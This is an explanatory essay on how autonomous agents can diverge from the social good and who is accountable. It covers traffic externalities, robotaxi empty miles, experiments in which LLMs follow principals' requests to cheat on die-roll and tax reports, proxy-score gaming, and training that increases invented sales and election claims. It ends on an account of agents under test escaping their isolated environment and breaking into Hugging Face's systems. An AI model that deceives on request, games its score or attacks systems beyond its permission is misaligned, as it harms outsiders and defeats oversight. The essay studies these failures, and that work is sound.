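# Autonomous agents in societal systems: why their behaviour can diverge from the social good, how it can be regulated, and who is accountable

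## Autonomous agents, the systems they act in, and what accountability means

An autonomous agent is software, or a machine controlled by software, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. These agents set prices in online shops, drive taxis, trade securities, screen job applications and operate other people's computer systems. Their actions affect people who never agreed to use them, such as pedestrians and job applicants. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists study whether such agents serve society, how governments can regulate them and who must answer for the harm they cause, but often attach different meanings to the same words.

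### What counts as an autonomous agent

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on a definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that even the leading AI companies define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that can also use tools, to direct its own process. A self-driving taxi fits OpenAI's definition but may not fit Anthropic's. Agents of the narrower kind, whose decisions come from an LLM, are called LLM agents.

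The academic definitions vary at least as much. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven of them. The broadest, from a 1995 textbook by Russell and Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would seem to include a thermostat. Two years later, Franklin and Graesser added that an autonomous agent acts over time, in pursuit of an agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy in all seven definitions and understand it as the capacity to act without step-by-step direction. That direction would normally come from the principal, the party the agent acts for.

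A fixed program lacks this capacity even when it runs unattended. For example, a standing order at a bank moves 500 pounds on the first of every month without anyone approving each payment, but the account holder has already chosen the sum, date and recipient. An agent selects among possible actions according to what it finds, and its principal may learn only afterwards which one it took.

The border between autonomous agents and other software is blurred, though. Some trading software reacts to the market thousands of times a day without anyone's approval, yet its programmers fixed each reaction beforehand. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collective behaviour of such programs to the firms that run them, and reserves autonomy for software that reasons and acts independently. That distinction suits a study of how agents behave among themselves,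 but someone who loses money in a market crash has little reason to care whether the software involved was autonomous.

Another reason a chatbot that only answers falls outside the definition is that it changes nothing except the text on a screen. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which convened a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and industry representatives, draws this contrast in its discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). IMDA says that generative AI tends to produce output on which a human then acts, whereas an agent can itself update a database, run code or call on another system. The same model can write out the steps for cancelling a subscription when a customer asks, or cancel it itself if the customer gives it a browser and a password.

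How much an agent does without human involvement is partly somebody's decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer. A company can require a very capable model to get approval before every payment, or let a crude one spend money unsupervised. If the company removes the approval step, others can ask it to explain that choice.

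### Societal systems and social welfare

Many automated systems work where everyone concerned wants the same thing, as when an autopilot lands a plane. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) contrasts such narrow functions with the control of millions of driverless cars or the allocation of labour and resources across an economy, where interests compete. A societal system is one that many parties use under shared rules, and in which one party's acts affect many others. In road traffic, for example, a car that brakes late for its passenger's comfort shifts risk to the person crossing the road. In a market, one seller's price affects what its customers pay and what its rivals can charge. In a public service such as housing allocation, software that moves one family up the list moves others down.

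Such a system includes rules as well as machines. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, imagine one for driverless transport, with owners, passengers, the public, road authorities, insurers, manufacturers, garages and regulators as stakeholders. The norms they specify forbid an owner to operate a car without a certificate of roadworthiness, for example, and allow a manufacturer to record operational data but not to share it without consent. A manufacturer could still listen to passengers' conversations and use them to target advertisements. This would break none of the norms but would damage the privacy they exist to protect. So an agent, or the company behind it, can comply with every rule of a system and still leave the people in it worse off.

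Social welfare measures whether people are better or worse off overall. It is the benefits of an outcome minus its costs, summed over everyone affected: W = Σ(bᵢ − cᵢ), where bᵢ is the benefit to person i and cᵢ the cost. Part of the cost may be an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Rahwan takes this idea from the economist Arthur Pigou and gives the example of driverless cars that raise the risk to pedestrians by putting too much weight on the safety of their passengers, who own the cars or pay for the ride.

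People disagree about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose that a navigation agent sends through traffic down a quiet street, saving a thousand drivers two minutes each and costing forty residents thirty minutes of sleep each. If a minute of driving counts the same as a minute of sleep, society gains 2,000 minutes and loses 1,200, for a net gain of 800. An egalitarian may reply that the loss falls heavily on a few people, while no driver would much miss two minutes. A libertarian would first ask whether the residents have any right to a quiet street. Chopra and Singh cite the economist Amartya Sen for the point that utilitarian, egalitarian and libertarian principles are not mutually compatible, so better traffic data would not settle the disagreement.

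A society cannot avoid this choice by maximising one good thing either. Rahwan observes that a speed limit of zero would eliminate road accidents but would also stop people from using the roads. Calling an agent "socially beneficial" is therefore incomplete without saying by what measure. The sum is the most convenient measure and is the default here, but it does not show who loses, so any judgement based on it should also identify the losers.

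### The parties behind an agent

IMDA distinguishes seven kinds of actor around an agent, including the firms that supply its tools and the platforms on which others build it, but four roles are enough for most purposes. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts the agent to use and decides what it may access and do. The user gives it tasks. The affected outsider takes no part in building, deploying or using the agent but bears some of the consequences.

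Suppose a hospital uses an LLM agent to keep surgical gloves in stock. The developer controls the model's training data, general tendencies and built-in safeguards. It knows how the model behaved in tests, but probably not that this hospital has connected it to a purchasing account. The hospital, as deployer, decides which suppliers the agent can order from, how much it may spend, and whether a large order needs a signature. It knows its own budget and wards but cannot retrain the model. The user is the stores manager, who tells the agent never to let stocks fall below four weeks' supply. She controls the wording of the instruction and knows what she meant by it, but may see the orders only in a weekly review. The agent then places an order that uses up the wholesaler's stock, and a small clinic across town cannot buy gloves there. The clinic has no control over any of this and may never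 learn that software placed the order.

Parties further along this chain know more about the particular use but have less power to alter the agent's basic behaviour, which IMDA treats as the main difficulty in dividing up responsibilities. The hospital might have foreseen a shortage but could not change how the model weighs an instruction, while the developer could change this but was poorly placed to foresee the shortage. The hospital did have one simple remedy, which was to limit the size of orders. One party can also fill several roles. A model developer that sells an assistant directly to consumers covers much of the chain alone, and a person who installs an agent on her own laptop is both deployer and user.

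### Accountability

If the clinic complains, somebody should have to answer. This is usually called accountability, but scholars use the word very loosely. One review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations found 113 different conceptions of it. In politics it is often little more than a term of praise, used as a synonym for good governance. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed a narrower meaning that many later writers have adopted. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

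In the glove case, the hospital could be the actor and a health inspectorate could be the forum. The hospital would explain why it let software place orders of any size. The inspectors would question the explanation, judge whether the arrangement was reasonable, and might order a spending limit or publish a critical report. The forum need not be the actor's principal or employer; courts and professional associations are neither. There is usually more than one forum. An auditor would examine the spending and a court would examine whether the purchase was legal, so the same conduct could pass one examination and fail another.

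The last element is contested. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens holds that unless a sanction is at least possible, the actor is only providing information at its own discretion. He still writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions", because an ombudsman with no power to punish may secure redress, and because a forum can also reward. On this definition, a hospital that publishes all its orders has not yet answered to anyone, so transparency alone is not accountability. Control is broader than accountability. For example, a spending limit that the hospital sets in advance directs the agent's behaviour without requiring anyone to justify anything.

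Accountability also differs from causation. A passenger who leaves a bus seat empty may be a cause of two strangers sitting together and later marrying, but nobody will ask the passenger to explain the marriage. An organisation, however, may have to account for an event it did not cause, as a hospital does when an intruder it cannot trace steals its patients' records.

Holding someone to account may or may not end in moral blame. Chopra and Singh develop Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case of a lender whose algorithm turns down creditworthy black applicants although it uses no racial criterion. In Chopra and Singh's version, a government agency calls the lender to account, finds that it neither foresaw the result nor acted carelessly, and clears it. The lender was accountable throughout but not blameworthy. If no one else meets the usual conditions for blame either, the case is what philosophers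 call a responsibility gap.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. It overlaps with accountability, because a court is one of the forums, but neither guarantees the other. Chopra and Singh describe a nurse who may not give a controlled drug without a physician's prescription and who could lose a bonus for breaking this rule. Accountability also requires the nurse to explain the breach, and the explanation may matter most, for instance if the patient was dying and no physician was at hand. If accountability were only the penalty, the nurse could choose to lose the bonus and would owe nobody an explanation. Conversely, a tribunal may find that a building contractor followed every safety regulation and owes nothing, but still recommend new precautions after hearing the contractor's account.

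### Agents as participants in accountability

In all these cases, a person or an organisation gives the account of the software. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, call such software an object of accountability and propose that it could also be a participant. A participating agent would keep the records it might need, answer questions about its conduct, demand accounts from other agents, and change its behaviour in response to the findings.

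They illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake. A delivery robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route, meets an obstacle that no map shows, and arrives hours late. By then the condition of the wounded has worsened. The human operator asks the robot for an account. It produces its planned path and explains the detour, and the rescue robot confirms its part. The operator then asks why the delivery robot did not request a new aerial survey. Its rules allowed that only for high-priority missions whose map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour for all the robots and sends a drone with the supplies. Later several mapping drones fail because the operator had also postponed their maintenance to get more frequent maps. This time a supervisor calls the operator to account and finds that he never consulted a technician.

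The scenario is invented, and Cranefield and Oren offer it as part of a research agenda, not as a description of a working system. It is most persuasive about learning, because questioning the robot uncovers a bad rule that a log of its movements might not have revealed. Two of Bovens's elements, explanation and consequences, are harder to supply. An explanation is worth having only if it is true, and IMDA warns that the reasoning an LLM agent writes out may not accurately represent how it reached its decision. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which it could face a sanction, but that holds only if someone has built the agent to treat the sanction as something to avoid. IMDA's working group took the view that AI agents are not legal persons and cannot meaningfully answer for harm. In the earthquake story, too, the robots get new rules, but a human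 has to answer for a bad decision. An agent can make itself easier to question, which would help any forum, but the clinic without gloves would still need a person or an organisation to hold to account.

The glove-buying agent can contribute to social harm in three ways. It may do exactly what the hospital wants and leave the clinic without gloves. It may pursue a goal nobody intended, as when the hospital scores it on price per glove and it buys gloves that tear. Finally, agents that are each competent at their own task can still produce a bad result together, as Lee and colleagues warn of agents in general. If every hospital's agent orders more whenever supplies tighten, gloves run out even though nobody set any of the agents to hoard.

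## When an agent helps the party it works for and harms others

Even when its software works correctly, an agent that does exactly what its principal wants can make society worse off, because others usually bear some of the harm the agent causes.

### Private cost and social cost

Suppose a courier firm's routing agent can send a van along a main road or past a school at closing time. The main road costs the firm £5 in wages and fuel and harms nobody. The school road costs the firm £4, but it causes £3 worth of delay and danger to parents and children. An agent that minimises the firm's costs takes the school road. The firm saves £1, other people lose £3, and society is £2 worse off.

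More generally, let p(a) be the cost of action a to the principal and e(a) its externality, counted as a cost. If every available action brings the same benefit (here, a delivered parcel), the agent picks the action with the lowest p(a), while social welfare is highest under the action with the lowest p(a) + e(a). These are often the same action. If the school road did only 50p of harm, its total cost to society would be £4.50, compared with £5 for the other route, so it would be the better choice overall. The two choices differ only when the additional harm to outsiders is larger than the principal's saving.

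Making the agent more capable does not help, since it only gets better at finding the £1 saving. A human driver might avoid the school out of habit or because the parents disapprove, and his employer would never hear about the lost pound. A routing agent that compares every route on every trip will find the saving each time.

### Two roads

In road traffic, the harm to others is mostly delay, as a textbook example illustrates. Two roads lead from a suburb to the city centre. The first is wide and always takes 60 minutes. The second is shorter but narrow, and takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of cars that use it. Every car is driverless and minimises its own passenger's travel time.

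As long as any cars remain on the first road, x is below 1 and the second road is faster. So cars keep switching until all of them are on the second road, which then takes 60 minutes. No car can gain by switching back, because the first road takes 60 minutes too.

The average travel time is T(x) = 60(1 − x) + 60x · x = 60(1 − x + x²). It is lowest at x = ½, where half the cars take 60 minutes and half take 30, for an average of 45. Dividing the average when all drivers minimise their own travel time by this lowest average gives 60/45 = 4/3, which game theorists call the price of anarchy.

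Everyone can lose time even when each car chooses the road that saves its own passenger time. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cars are already on the second road, which therefore takes 54 minutes. When one more car joins them, the time rises to 54.06 minutes. Its passenger saves almost six minutes compared with the first road. Each of the other 900 cars loses less than four seconds, which nobody would notice, but together they lose 54 minutes. An agent that counts only its own passenger's time ignores that loss.

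The loss can be much larger than a third. The ratio of 4/3 is the worst possible for any road network whose travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, but real roads tend to flow well up to a point and then clog. If the second road took 60x¹⁰ minutes, all the cars would still end up on it and take an hour. The best division, with about 79% on the second road, would average 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy would be about 3.5.

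Human drivers behave in much the same way, so autonomous agents did not create this problem. The outcome depends on who bears the delay. If one company owned all 1,000 cars and wanted to keep total travel time down, it would divide them evenly, because any delay one car caused would fall on the company's other cars. Road charges, or routing agents that weigh other drivers' time, could produce the same division, though a passenger would have good reason to avoid an agent that might send her by a slower route.

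### Cruising instead of parking

People would make the trips in the two-road example anyway. A driverless car can also make trips that no human driver would bother with, because nobody has to sit in it. In *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, Millard-Ball (2019) asked what such a car would do after dropping its owner in a city centre where parking is expensive.

Parking fees do much to keep cars out of city centres. They typically far exceed the cost of fuel. When Millard-Ball wrote, parking cost $35 a day in Paris and $47 in Sydney. In central Portland, Oregon, a daily fee of $6 reduced the share of people driving alone from 62% to 46%. A driverless car can avoid the fee by looking for a free space on a street further out, driving home and coming back later, or cruising, which means circling until its owner wants it.

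Cruising can cost very little if the car goes slowly, because electricity, tyres, maintenance and much of a car's depreciation depend mainly on distance. Millard-Ball estimates that cruising in an electric car costs $1.98 an hour at 14 km/h, the average speed on monitored streets in downtown San Francisco in the afternoon peak. At 2 km/h, the hourly cost falls to $0.48, even though each kilometre costs more (about 24 cents instead of 14). Drivers who paid to park downtown paid $2.94 an hour on average, so cruising would cost less than the average fee even at normal speeds, and about a sixth as much in a traffic jam.

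So the owner of a cruising car saves the most money where traffic is slowest, and a car that joins slow traffic makes it slower. When there are several cruising cars, their owners save the most if the cars all use the same streets and block one another. The cars can gradually end up on the same streets without communicating if each one turns into the most congested street at every junction.

Millard-Ball tested this in a traffic simulation of downtown San Francisco. He released 7,500 cruising cars, one every two seconds. At each junction, a car took the street with the lowest speed. It avoided blocked streets, since it might not get out in time to collect its owner. Once in a hundred turns, it chose at random so that the simulation would not get stuck. By the time 4,000 cars were cruising, less than 15% of the number parked downtown at the busiest hour, their speed had fallen below 2 km/h.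 Cars that turned at random instead went about 5 km/h faster. When Millard-Ball dropped the rule against entering blocked streets, speeds fell below 0.5 km/h and the cost of cruising fell to $0.29 an hour.

He then took the 86,453 car trips made to downtown San Francisco on a typical weekday in 2015 and assigned each one its cheapest option. About 39% already had free parking, usually from an employer, and kept it. Another 13% moved to free street spaces and 8% went home. The largest group, 40%, cruised. The average cost of parking, or of avoiding it, fell from $4.66 per trip to $0.48.

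Millard-Ball estimates that car travel to, from and within downtown would rise by 106%. Empty cars account for only about 8 percentage points of this, because cruising, going home and driving to distant spaces would add 2.8 km to an average round trip of 36.3 km. The other 98 points come from new trips that people would make because parking had become almost free. The estimate of new trips assumes a price elasticity of −0.3, a typical figure for how strongly drivers respond to parking prices. With other elasticities reported for San Francisco and other assumptions about the cost of cruising, the total increase ranges from 62% to 152%.

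I would trust the incentive more than the size of the increase.

The elasticity comes from past experience with human drivers, and the study applies it to a 90% fall in price. The calculation also leaves out reactions by garages, employers or the city, and any limit on how many more cars the streets could hold. The simulation contained only cruising cars, with no buses, cyclists or ordinary traffic. Millard-Ball notes that real speeds would therefore be lower. The simulation also left out the possibility that other road users would obstruct the cars' strategy or complain about it.

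He describes the analysis as an illustration of the likely direction and magnitude, not a prediction. His university, UC Santa Cruz, was less careful in *Mean streets*, which said that self-driving cars "will" cruise to avoid paying and that as few as 2,000 of them would slow downtown traffic to under 2 miles per hour. The paper's figures are 4,000 cars and 2 kilometres per hour. The study is best read as a conditional forecast of what privately owned driverless cars would do if their owners cared only about cost and nobody changed the rules.

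### What robotaxi fleets have done so far

Driverless taxis now provide some real mileage to compare with this forecast. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has run a full-time commercial service in San Francisco since August 2023 and has to report its mileage to the California Public Utilities Commission. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses these reports up to December 2025, covering about 14 million trips and 86 million miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses a later compilation that runs to September 2026. Both count a mile as empty if no passenger is on board, including the drive to a pick-up.

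Human-driven services such as Uber also cover many empty miles. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) estimates the share of empty miles in Toronto. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) gives a figure for New York from a report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans.

| Fleet and period | Share of distance without a passenger | Source |
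|---|---|---|
| Waymo, California, August 2023 | 64% | Abdelhalim |
| Waymo, California, second half of 2025 | 43–45% | Abdelhalim |
| Waymo, California, second quarter of 2026 | 41.1% | Hubbard |
| Waymo, California, third quarter of 2026 | 47.9% | Hubbard |
| Human-driven ride-hailing, Toronto, 2025 | about 33% | Young and colleagues |
| Human-driven ride-hailing, New York, 2026 report | about 33% | Streetsblog New York City |

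The share of miles that Waymo's cars drove empty fell as the service grew, then rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, the cars drove 18% more miles while rides fell by 3%, and the miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new service areas, or that they may have been badly distributed after a pause in freeway driving. The filings do not show which explanation is right, and one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

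It is also unclear whether robotaxis are worse than human drivers in this respect. The Hunter College report compares Waymo in California with Uber and Lyft in New York, and finds that the robotaxis drive about 15% more total miles per passenger mile. But New York is much denser, so the next passenger is usually closer, as Arielle Fleisher, a policy manager at Waymo, points out in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026). Abdelhalim, who has no such stake, cites an earlier estimate that human-driven ride-hailing cars carry no passengers for more than 40% of their miles.

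The forecast was about cars that circle to avoid parking, and on that point the evidence looks better for Waymo. According to the Hunter College report, California's robotaxis spend roughly 58% of their empty time parked. Fleisher says this is because Waymo pays for the energy, wear and risk of every empty mile, whereas Uber and Lyft leave those costs to their drivers. Waymo is arguing its own case here, but a fleet owner that pays for each mile does have a reason to avoid unnecessary ones.

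That reason covers only Waymo's own costs. Waymo pays for the electricity its empty car uses, but it doesn't compensate the bus passengers stuck behind it. Parking also affects other people, because the car takes up kerb space they could use. In Streetsblog San Francisco's *Op-Ed* (2026), a contributor asks why one of the world's most valuable companies should get that space for free when residents pay for it.

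Robotaxis might have to keep moving if they could not wait at the kerb. Researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley simulated 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco, with and without a ban on waiting there. In *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*, an interview with Hubbard (2026), Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, says that the ban increased total mileage by 60%. Waymo approached the researchers and helped design the experiments, although Hyland says that it supplied no data and that the researchers made the final choices. More importantly, the software gives an idle car short invented trips whenever it cannot park, so the simulation shows how many miles circling would add, but not whether a company would choose to circle. San Francisco currently has no such ban, as the Streetsblog contributor points out.

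None of this refutes Millard-Ball. He expected a fleet owner to send idle taxis either to cruise or to find free street parking, and Waymo's cars do find free parking. Unlike private cars, they also have a reason to stay out of traffic jams, because a taxi crawling at 2 km/h would reach its next passenger late. By the end of 2025 a Waymo car waited about 18 minutes between rides, while the private cars in Millard-Ball's data stayed downtown for 3.6 hours on average, which leaves plenty of time to sit in a jam. A proper test would need many privately owned driverless cars in a city centre with expensive parking and few free spaces.

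Broader forecasts predict much smaller increases. *Study: AVs Will Super-Charge VMT* (Streetsblog USA, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington pooled 26 earlier studies and found a predicted increase of about 6% in vehicle miles if US cities shifted to autonomous vehicles. This is consistent with a doubling downtown, where parking fees are high and owners have the most to gain by avoiding them, but nobody should apply the San Francisco figure to a whole country.

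### How delegation changes what people ask for

In these traffic examples, the principal wants the same thing whether a person or a machine carries it out. But people may ask an agent to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

The experimenters began with a standard test of honesty. Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one US cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60, with the experimenters paying the extra 25.

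Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and differed in how they instructed it:

- With explicit rules, the participant stated which number the program should report for each face of the die.
- With training examples, the participant chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes.
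- With a general goal, the participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of participants who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who gave the program explicit rules, 50% of those who gave it training examples and 15% of those who used the dial. In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

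Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's moral reluctance to cheat, which comes partly from not wanting to see themselves as cheats. Participants who write rules have to state that a 1 should become a 6, while those who turn a dial towards profit never have to mention a false report. They see a similar pattern in ride-hailing software that was set to maximise profit and urged drivers to relocate so as to trigger higher prices. The explanation is plausible for the dial, but it does not explain why honesty also fell by 20 percentage points with explicit rules. The researchers had not expected this drop, and it seems that handing over the task makes some people less honest even when they have to spell out the lie.

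The 15% figure depends on how honesty was scored. Only the extreme "maximize accuracy" setting counted as honest, so someone who moved the dial one notch from it counted as a partial cheat, as did someone who stopped one notch short of maximum profit. The effect of a vague goal does not seem to depend on this scoring, because the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported die rolls instead of these categories. The findings also held when they changed the labels on the dial.

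### Who follows a dishonest instruction

People now usually instruct LLM agents in ordinary language, as they would an employee. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human and for a machine. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent readers put the share at 40%. There was no good evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to. The large effects in the earlier experiments therefore seem to depend on how people give instructions, not simply on whether a machine receives them.

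Human agents complied with requests to cheat less often than LLM agents did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them to comply. They gave the same instructions to four LLMs: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When the principal asked for full cheating, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three 98%. Many of the human agents reported honestly, even though this cost them money.

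A fourth study used a tax-reporting task instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Unlike the die-roll task, this one had an obvious victim, since each undeclared dollar reduced the donation. Principals intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The LLMs cheated less here than in the die-roll task, but still complied with about 60% of requests for full cheating. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across both tasks.

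These results suggest that employees' consciences prevent some dishonesty. Judging by these experiments, if 100 managers each ask a human agent for a fully dishonest report, between 60 and 75 of the agents will not deliver it. Replacing those agents with the LLMs would leave about 5 refusals in the die-roll task and 40 in the tax task, even if no manager became less honest. Cheap agents may also lead people to delegate more tasks, which would increase the number of dishonest requests. However, written instructions to a machine can leave evidence that a private conversation with an employee does not.

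The safeguards that were easiest to apply helped least. Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put each one either in the system message, where a developer or deployer normally puts standing instructions, or at the end of the principal's message. The prohibition at the end of the principal's message worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, it was the only warning that stopped GPT-4o, Claude and Llama from cheating in most cases, whereas GPT-4 responded well to all of them. In the tax task, milder warnings at the end of the principal's message also worked for most models.

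This makes outsiders harder to protect. A developer can easily add one general warning for all customers, but cannot write a specific prohibition for every way a customer might cheat. The prohibition works best in the message that the principal controls, but the principal is the one asking the agent to lie.

By late 2026 all four models were several generations old, so their compliance rates may not predict how current agents behave. Newer models are not necessarily safer, since the oldest of the four responded most to warnings. The findings about human principals do not depend on the model in the same way, but they come from American participants playing for cents. The same team ran both the second and fourth studies, which support the results of the first and third.

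### When delegation makes people more generous

Delegation could encourage selfishness long before LLMs existed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose others to divide money on their behalf. They tended to choose whoever would give away the least, and donations fell. Köbis and colleagues let principals select an agent by its record of past die-roll reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

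But in the 2022 paper's own experiment, people who delegated their decisions to artificial agents behaved more cooperatively. The experiment used a collective risk dilemma, a game in which group members pay into a common fund and risk losing what they have kept if the fund falls short of a target.

The difference may depend on who is harmed by a selfish choice. A player who pays too little into the common fund may lose her own money along with everyone else's, so an agent that contributes reliably serves both her and the group. A participant who inflates a die roll loses nothing, because the experimenter pays. The experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot prove this explanation, but it fits the courier and parking examples. The firm's van delays other people rather than the firm, and the owner of a cruising car is already at work when the traffic behind it stops.

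## When an agent pursues a goal nobody intended

In the parking and die-roll cases, the principals got what they wanted and other people were harmed. An agent can also harm outsiders while failing its own principal. This usually happens because nobody can express a purpose such as "decide claims fairly" in a form that software can calculate. The developer or deployer instead picks a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what they want, and the agent raises the score in a way that does not serve the purpose.

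### How a score comes apart from its purpose

Suppose a benefits office with a backlog scores an agent on how many claims it closes each day. If the agent reviews each claim carefully, it closes 20 and decides 19 of them correctly. If it rejects every incomplete claim unread, it closes 60, but only 30 of those decisions are correct, because some of the people it rejects are entitled to benefits and have merely left out a payslip.

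A wrong decision may leave a family without rent money, so suppose it does three times as much harm as a right one does good. With r right decisions and w wrong ones, the true value is r − 3w, but the score is r + w because wrong decisions also add a point. Careful review gives 19 right decisions and 1 wrong one, for a true value of 19 − 3 = 16 and a score of 20. Rejecting claims unread gives 30 right and 30 wrong, for a true value of 30 − 90 = −60 and a score of 60.

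The score still has some use, however. The agent could work in a third way, reading every claim but spending less time on each.

| Way of working | Claims closed (the score) | Right | Wrong | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 20 | 19 | 1 | 16 |
| Quicker review | 30 | 27 | 3 | 18 |
| Rejecting incomplete claims unread | 60 | 30 | 30 | −60 |

An agent that can only choose how long to spend on each file will move from careful to quicker review, which improves both the score and the true value. A more capable agent, or one with more freedom, also finds the last option, which doubles the score again and does great damage. The office chose its score for ordinary casework, where closing more claims means helping more people. Stronger optimisation takes the agent beyond ordinary casework, and nobody has checked that this still holds there. If the agent could edit the case database,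 it might even mark every claim as closed without deciding any.

The office could deduct three points for each error, but it would have to find the errors first. If it counts a decision as an error only when a tribunal reverses it, and one in ten wrongly rejected claimants appeals and wins, the office finds three of the 30 errors. Rejecting claims unread then scores 57 − 9 = 48, while careful review still scores no more than 20.

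An agent may pursue a score because its deployer tells it to, as here, or because its developer trained it on one. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Habits learned this way can carry over to tasks that nobody graded.

### Training a model to win over an audience

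El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when the score is an audience's approval. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A third model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 different customers, voters or readers, who compared two messages at a time, commented on them and picked one.

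El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then wrote about new products, candidates and stories, and GPT-4o checked their messages for misleading or invented claims. The table shows the results of the second version, which had a higher average win rate than the first. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

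| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Messages with deceptive content, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

Deceptive content increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. A customer who sees only the pitch cannot tell an invented detail from a real one, so training will reinforce an invented detail if it makes the pitch more attractive.

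The paper's summary gives more dramatic figures: 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. But the "sales" and "votes" are win rates with the simulated audience, and the first two pairs combine results from different models or training methods. The 188.6% is a relative increase, with disinformation rising from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts.

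Deception also did not always go with success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more persuasive, which suggests that the training itself caused some of the increase in deception, whether or not deception helped the model win. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

A simulated customer never receives the watch case, so she can't return it or leave a bad review. Real sellers have to consider such reactions, which might make made-up claims less profitable. El and Zou did show pairs of the Llama model's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). That is close to the simulated result, so the simulation seems a fair guide to first impressions of a sales pitch. The test with real people does not show how voters or readers would respond, or what buyers do once they discover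 the truth.

Whether the silicone claim is a failure also depends on the seller. An honest seller would be appalled to find it in an advertisement, but an unscrupulous one might be content with it. In that case the agent, like the cruising car, is serving its principal at someone else's expense, here the customer's.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment.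 OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag. Each agent had instructions to use only one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

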